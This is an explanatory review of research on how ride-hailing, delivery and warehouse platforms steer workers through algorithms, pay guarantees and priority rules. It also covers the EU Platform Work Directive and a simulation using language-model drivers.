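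Candogan and Wu (2023) derive how much a platform should reveal about demand to steer drivers, according to a literature review in Wang and Fielbaum's *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026). Selective disclosure doesn't have to hurt drivers. In the example with ten drivers, the platform could show the six requests to only six of them, which would prevent the crowding that a map for everyone might cause. But a driver can't easily tell whether the platform's selection is harmful. Wang and Fielbaum also cite Lian and colleagues (2026), who argue that one has to judge a platform's transparency, control and pay together. For instance, a vague map does less harm if the platform pays drivers for wasted trips.

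In focus groups that Ashkrof and colleagues ran before their survey, some Uber drivers, particularly experienced ones, said they ignored the surge and high-demand areas on the maps. They believed the platform was not reporting these areas in real time because it wanted to steer drivers to particular places. The theory shows why a platform might do this, but neither the theory nor the focus groups show that Uber did.

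### When drivers say they would move

The survey of 576 Uber and Lyft drivers, which ran from November 2020 to February 2021, measured what would persuade them to move. Each driver saw several imaginary situations set at the end of a trip and chose one of the four options described earlier. Ashkrof and colleagues varied details such as the surge bonus ($1 to $3), the driving time to each area (5 to 20 minutes) and the availability of parking to estimate how much each affected the choice.

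Drivers were more likely to head for a surge area if the bonus was larger and less likely if the area was further away. An extra dollar made up for about nine extra minutes of driving. That is about $6.60 an hour before fuel costs, less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. Drivers did not actually have to make the trip, so they may have underestimated its cost.

Ashkrof and colleagues' survey also offered drivers a guaranteed bonus for driving to a high-demand area, which the platforms did not. A surge bonus pays only if the driver picks up a passenger. They report that drivers were about 60% more sensitive to the guaranteed bonus than to surge pricing, which makes sense if drivers dislike risking an empty trip. However, this figure comes from a model that leaves out drivers' characteristics, and the difference shrinks to about 7% in the model that includes them. The survey supports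 the conclusion that a guaranteed bonus would attract drivers, but it is much weaker evidence that the bonus would work better than surge pricing.

Drivers with less than a year's experience were less inclined to wait or cruise on their own, and highly satisfied drivers were more inclined to go to high-demand areas. Drivers were also more willing to follow the app in scenarios where they had completed more trips that day. Ashkrof and colleagues suggest that a good shift builds trust, although these shifts were hypothetical.

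The models explain little of the variation in drivers' choices. The survey took place during the pandemic, when demand was unusual, and it measures only what drivers say they would do. The field data from the Asian ride-hailing platform are better evidence of how drivers act, and they show that drivers resisted suggestions that conflicted with their own experience.

### Priority for drivers who work long hours

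A platform can influence when drivers work by giving some of them better access to trips. *Driving the Drivers* (Chen, Luo and Yuan, 2024) studies such an algorithm using observational data from a leading ride-hailing company in Asia. The company normally offers a request to drivers within three kilometres and gives priority to those with higher scores. Drivers earn points for the hours they spend carrying passengers, and earn more at certain times of day. Their score is the total for the past 30 days. The app shows drivers their score and the formula, and explains that a higher score brings higher priority.

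Drivers favoured by the algorithm earned 8% more per hour than the others. They received more requests, waited less between them and got passengers who were less likely to cancel. Chen and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the favoured drivers earned more by choosing better locations, being more selective about orders or driving faster. They call these drivers "high-performing" because of their hours and schedules, but the two groups could be equally efficient and provide equally good service.

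The system can get people to work hours they would refuse for the hourly pay alone. Suppose a driver works six hours a day at $20 an hour and could join the favoured group by adding two hours late at night, which the driver wouldn't work for less than $25 each. As a favoured driver, they would earn $21.60 an hour for all eight hours, or $172.80 a day, up from $120. The two extra hours add $52.80, or $26.40 each, so the driver accepts them. Someone who can't work at night because of childcare earns less for the same daytime work.

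Chen and colleagues then used a model of drivers, passengers and the platform to estimate what would happen without this priority. If fares stayed the same, the platform's revenue would fall by 12.16%, and the total benefit to everyone involved, after costs, would fall by 7.16%. More drivers would choose flexible schedules, and those who switched would be 3.51% better off. If the platform could change its fares, it would raise them by 7.79% to rebalance supply and demand.

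The model predicts that young, male and local drivers would benefit most from the change. Drivers from outside the city tend to work long hours anyway, so they would lose their advantage and get little in return. Women and older drivers who currently have high priority would also tend to lose, but women are more likely to want flexible hours, so the overall effect on women is unclear.

The 8% difference comes from actual earnings, but the welfare figures depend on the model's assumptions about how drivers and passengers would respond. Both come from one company, and the rules described here applied in one city in 2018.

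### Priority for drivers with good records

In *More Than a Match*, Chen and Sun (2025) studied a freight platform in China that favours drivers with good records. Customers post a delivery, nearby drivers apply, and an algorithm picks one of the applicants. The customer can then look at the driver's rating and other details, and cancel without penalty. The data cover 34,802 requests and 3,124 drivers in one large city from 18 to 31 August 2022.

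The platform does not publish how it assigns orders, so Chen and Sun trained a model to predict which applicant would get each order. The platform seemed to favour drivers with higher behaviour scores (which it calculates itself), better ratings, longer experience on the platform and more completed orders. Drivers who ranked high on these measures earned about 15% more per hour than lower-ranked drivers working in the same hour, because they received more orders and drove longer distances.

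Unlike priority for long hours, this system clearly benefits customers, who were less likely to cancel when they got a high-ranked driver. But it can prolong early differences between drivers, because a newcomer needs completed orders to rank higher and a low rank makes those orders harder to get. Two equally careful drivers could therefore earn different amounts for some time just because one joined earlier.

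In a simulation where the platform picked applicants at random, its commission revenue fell by about 3.5%. High-ranked drivers were 2.37% worse off and low-ranked drivers about 2% better off. Customers were also worse off because they got less suitable drivers. Giving high-ranked drivers more priority raised revenue only up to a point. Beyond that, so many low-ranked drivers stopped working that the platform lost more from having fewer drivers than it gained from fewer cancellations.

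Chen and Sun describe their paper as very preliminary. The 15% gap is not due only to the algorithm, since experienced drivers may be better at choosing which orders to apply for.

### A guaranteed share of the fare

In February 2024, Lyft guaranteed drivers in selected American markets at least 70% of what their passengers paid each week, after taxes and other external fees. It also began showing them how much the passenger had paid and how much Lyft had kept for every ride. Previously, drivers saw only their own earnings for each ride and a weekly total of passengers' payments.

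Lyft guarantees drivers at least 70% of what their passengers pay each week after fees. If passengers paid $1,000 after fees and the driver had earned $660, Lyft would add $40. A driver who had already earned $750 would get nothing extra. The guarantee limits Lyft's share of the fares but does not set a minimum wage, so a driver may still earn very little in a quiet week.

Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026), in *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, used Lyft's staggered introduction of the policy as a natural experiment. The policy began in Los Angeles three months before it began in two neighbouring markets. Once a driver completed a trip that ended in Los Angeles, the policy applied wherever they drove. The data cover about 47 million rides and 75,482 drivers.

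The policy increased drivers' weekly hours by between 8.6% and 33.3%, depending on the method and which drivers Li and colleagues compared. Drivers also completed more trips and earned more per trip and per hour. The increase in hours was 26% larger for full-time drivers than for part-time drivers. The policy had stronger effects on drivers who had previously received a smaller share of fares, as one would expect if the guarantee mattered to them. Passengers responded to the better supply by opening the app and completing bookings more often. Li and colleagues conclude that drivers' gains did not reduce Lyft's earnings or worsen the service to passengers.

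However, the study counts only the time from accepting a ride to dropping off the passenger. A driver who spends 30 hours in the car, ten of them waiting for requests, counts as working 20 hours. If the driver earns $500, the study's method gives $25 an hour, but the driver makes less than $17 for each hour in the car. The estimates therefore don't show whether drivers earned more per hour when waiting time is included. Drivers may also have moved some of the extra hours to Lyft from rival platforms rather than working more.

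Drivers received the guarantee and the ride-by-ride figures at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The figures could increase trust by showing drivers that Lyft was keeping less than they feared, or reduce it by showing that Lyft had taken an unusually large cut of one ride. Li and colleagues use differences between groups of drivers to separate the effects of the guarantee and the figures, and report some evidence that transparency may have led drivers to behave strategically. Giving a random group of drivers the figures without the guarantee would be a clearer test.

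### When declining has a price

A recommendation that a worker can decline becomes an assignment in practice if declining means losing enough future work. Chen, Luo and Yuan, citing press reports, give the example of the delivery company DoorDash, where a worker who turns down a long-distance delivery may stop receiving requests. A worker who needs the next order may not feel free to decline, even though the app allows it.

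A worker who cares only about money will follow a recommendation when

expected earnings from following > expected earnings from own choice − cost of declining.

Suppose a courier expects to make $6 from the delivery that the app suggests and $9 from waiting for a better one. With no penalty, the courier should decline. Now suppose that declining lowers the courier's priority for five hours, which cuts their normal earnings of $20 an hour by 8%, or $1.60. The penalty is then 5 × $1.60, or $8. Waiting is now worth only $1, so the courier accepts the $6 delivery.

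High adherence under such a rule is weak evidence that workers trust the recommendations, since the courier in the example still thinks the app is wrong. The company also loses the benefit of what the courier knows and the app doesn't. A courier who knows that a restaurant is running 40 minutes late may accept the order anyway to avoid the penalty, which keeps both the courier and the customer waiting.

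A penalty can be implicit. On the ride-hailing platform with priority scores, an order earns an average of 0.3 points and a typical screen in the paper shows a driver with 236.6 points, so missing one order barely changes the score. The pressure comes from the 30-day total, which drops if the driver takes a week off or stops working the hours that earn extra points.

A $5 bonus for moving to a recommended zone gives drivers the same incentive as a $5 penalty for staying put, but only the penalty lowers the earnings of drivers who stay. Lyft's bonus for entering a recommended zone, described earlier, therefore leaves drivers freer to use their own judgement than a rule that sends fewer trips to those who stay away.

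A regulator who wants to know whether workers can really decline recommendations should look at what happens to them afterwards. Lower earnings the next day among workers who declined would not prove that they were penalised, because workers who often decline may want to work less. A better test would exempt randomly chosen workers from any consequences and tell them so. If they then follow recommendations much less often, penalties were a major reason they had complied.

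### Choosing from a list

Workers may be better off choosing from several recommended tasks than being given one they can't refuse. In a field experiment described in *Algorithm As Boss Or Coworker*, Kyung randomly divided members of one of Asia's largest unions for delivery riders into three groups. An algorithm decided which orders the first group delivered, the second group chose from a list of orders the algorithm recommended, and the third worked without an algorithm.

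Riders who chose from the list took longer to deliver than those who had no choice, but they made more profit. They also reported a greater sense of autonomy and proficiency than either of the other groups. Surprisingly, they felt more autonomous than riders with no algorithm, possibly because a short list of reasonable orders is easier to choose from than everything on offer, particularly while riding through traffic.

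Kyung measured profit relative to distance travelled, which may not match what riders earn for their time. If choosing raised profit per kilometre by 10% but each kilometre took 15% longer, riders would earn about 4% less per hour. The published summary gives the direction of the results but not the size of the effects or the number of riders, so it cannot be used to estimate how much a platform or its riders could gain. All the riders belonged to a union and may have valued control over their work more than other riders do.

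### Control and wellbeing

*When Algorithms Manage Humans* (Arunkumar, Nivethitha and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 464 gig workers in Indian cities who delivered food or parcels or drove for ride-hailing platforms. The workers answered questions about their performance and wellbeing, how closely algorithms constrained and monitored them, and how well the platform treated them in areas such as training, pay and feedback.

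Workers who reported better treatment also reported better wellbeing, and this link was about equally strong at every level of algorithmic control. The link between good treatment and performance was weakest at moderate levels of control, which Arunkumar and colleagues call the "murky middle". They argue that moderate control gets in workers' way without making clear what is expected of them, whereas strict control can work well if its rules are clear and workers can challenge mistakes.

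A courier who freely chooses the order of stops can put extra effort to good use, and so can one who gets an exact route and knows how the platform scores it. A courier who can change the route but suspects that some changes lower their score may not know where extra effort will help.

The survey does not test this explanation well, because its scale mainly measured how intense the control was, not how clear. It also relied on workers' own ratings, collected at a single time. Workers who feel well may rate their platform more kindly, and platforms with moderate control may attract different people. The results also do not show that more algorithmic control is harmless, because they concern how much good treatment helps at different levels of control. Wellbeing could be lower overall under strict control even if good treatment helped just as much.

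### Working to a measured pace

Cheon and Erickson spent two years studying workers at Amazon's fulfilment centres, interviewing 16 people and observing workers' online communities. The company tracks work through handheld devices and barcodes on products and employees' badges, and uses the data to calculate productivity rates. Its system mostly assigns work rather than recommending it, so the study mainly shows what happens when workers have little formal freedom to deviate.

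The records did not always match the work people had done, and someone then had to sort out the discrepancy. This technical problem is also a fairness problem, because a worker who spends ten minutes clearing a blocked aisle will look slower than a colleague who walked past the obstruction if the system records only the items they scanned. Cheon and Erickson also report that workers felt the company treated them as numbers.

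Workers responded with what they called "tricks" to gain some control over how the system measured them. Cheon and Erickson compare these with the "work games" that the sociologist Michael Burawoy observed in a factory decades earlier. Machine operators there competed with themselves to beat their quotas, which made dull work more satisfying and increased the factory's output. Workers who use tricks can likewise resist the system and go along with it at the same time.

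This makes it harder to treat adherence or output as a sign that workers accept an algorithm. Someone who beats the target every day may be enjoying a private challenge, avoiding a supervisor's attention, or both. Amazon's staffing software raises another difficulty, because managers' freedom to override it does not give the workers being moved any say.

Ethnography is useful for finding practices that company records miss, but 16 interviews cannot show how common those practices are. People who discuss their work online may also be unhappier with it than their colleagues. Other warehouse workers have welcomed algorithms. Alibaba pickers, for example, felt more fairly treated when a machine seemed to assign their lists. But they were judging how the company assigned tasks, while the workers in Cheon and Erickson's study were mostly reacting to how their employer measured their pace.

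### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, gives people who work through digital platforms new rights over automated decisions. According to Wang and Fielbaum, Article 9 requires a platform to tell workers which main factors its automated systems consider, how much weight each factor carries, and how workers' own behaviour affects the decisions. The rules cover decisions about pay and task pricing. The platform must explain its logic in plain language but does not have to publish its formulas.

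The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that workers also have the right to have a person review significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. A courier could learn from the general information under Article 9 that declining orders lowers their priority. A review of a particular decision could help a courier whose priority fell because the app wrongly recorded a refusal when their phone lost its signal.

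If ignoring a suggestion affects which trips a driver gets later, the directive's duty to explain how behaviour affects decisions would seem to cover that effect, even though an optional suggestion may not itself seem like a decision about the driver. The directive could therefore expose hidden penalties for declining suggestions, though disclosure alone would not remove them.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four of the 27 did so in time (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) counted three in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth is probably Lithuania, which is listed with those three in the keywords of a Hungarian report (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország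 tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Hungary missed the deadline.

About half of the countries that had not yet adopted a law were debating one, according to Simet and Bacciarelli, and France was still drafting its own. The European Commission urged governments to act quickly, and those that fail to do so risk fines. The delay matters to workers because a directive binds governments, so a courier in a country without a national law generally can't enforce the new rights against a private platform. Unions also warn that some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws, according to Stawiska.

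### What happens when drivers know the rules

In an October 2026 simulation, Wang and Fielbaum tested what might happen when a ride-hailing platform has to explain its repositioning rules. The simulated drivers are language models, each instructed to maximise its own net income. The main version has 500 drivers in Manhattan and 52,461 ride requests based on taxi records from one day in March 2016. The platform offers to pay drivers to move to another zone, and they can accept, stay where they are or move elsewhere unpaid.

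Wang and Fielbaum compared two ways of choosing these offers. A reactive policy sends drivers to places where the platform has just lost requests because no car was available. An anticipatory policy forecasts demand and makes an offer only if the expected extra commission exceeds the payment. They first ran both policies with drivers who obeyed every instruction.

| Every driver obeys | Reactive | Anticipatory |
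|---|---|---|
| Platform's daily profit | $136,500 | $136,600 |
| Average driver's daily income | $592 | $520 |
| Income that 90% of drivers exceed | $513 | $284 |
| Income that 10% of drivers exceed | $672 | $685 |

The platform would have no financial reason to prefer either policy, but drivers earn less on average under the anticipatory one, and some earn far less than others. This is because the platform makes few offers and leaves drivers who follow its recommendations waiting in quiet zones.

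Obedience can also reduce a worker's own earnings. Under the anticipatory policy, 100 language-model drivers made their own choices without knowing the rules, while the other 400 obeyed. The independent drivers earned $612 a day and the obedient drivers earned $520. Most of the advantage came from leaving zones with few passengers. This did not reduce the obedient drivers' earnings, because the independent drivers mainly served passengers who would otherwise have gone without a car. Under the reactive policy, however, the independent drivers' gains came largely at the expense of the obedient ones.

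To test the effect of disclosure, Wang and Fielbaum gave all 500 language-model drivers a six-paragraph description of the rules, at the level of detail the directive requires, and compared the results with those of the same drivers without the description.

| Every driver chooses | Reactive | Anticipatory |
|---|---|---|
| Offers accepted, rules hidden | 22% | 19% |
| Offers accepted, rules disclosed | 75% | 73% |
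| Effect of disclosure on a driver's daily income | −$2.80 | +$4.70 |
| Effect of disclosure on the platform's daily profit | −$5,420 | +$330 |

Disclosing the rules to drivers more than tripled adherence but changed their income by less than 1%. Under the reactive policy, drivers who didn't know the rules often declined a paid offer and then moved unpaid, in many cases to where the platform wanted them. Once they knew the rules, they took the payment. The platform paid more for moves it had previously gotten for free and earned slightly less commission, so its profit fell by 3.7%.

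The results predict how drivers who use AI assistants would behave, but they are a weak guide to how people would behave without them. The language models read all the rules, answered every test question about them correctly, and had detailed figures for demand and fares in every zone. They worked from four in the morning until midnight and had no memory beyond a short history of recent events. Human drivers get tired, skim the terms and remember wasted trips from the week before.

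The effect on the platform may also depend on which language model the drivers use. Wang and Fielbaum tried two models in a smaller version with three zones and ten drivers. Under the reactive policy, disclosure reduced the platform's profit with the first model and raised it with the second. They used only the first in Manhattan, partly because it was much cheaper to run. The 3.7% loss there could therefore become a gain with a different model.

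The directive is being introduced unevenly, which makes it possible to study its effects on real drivers. Where a platform starts explaining its rules in some countries before others, researchers could compare how adherence and earnings change in each, as Li and colleagues did for Lyft's markets. They would need records from before the change, and would have to separate the effect of disclosure from the effects of other new rights, such as employee status, that may begin at the same time.
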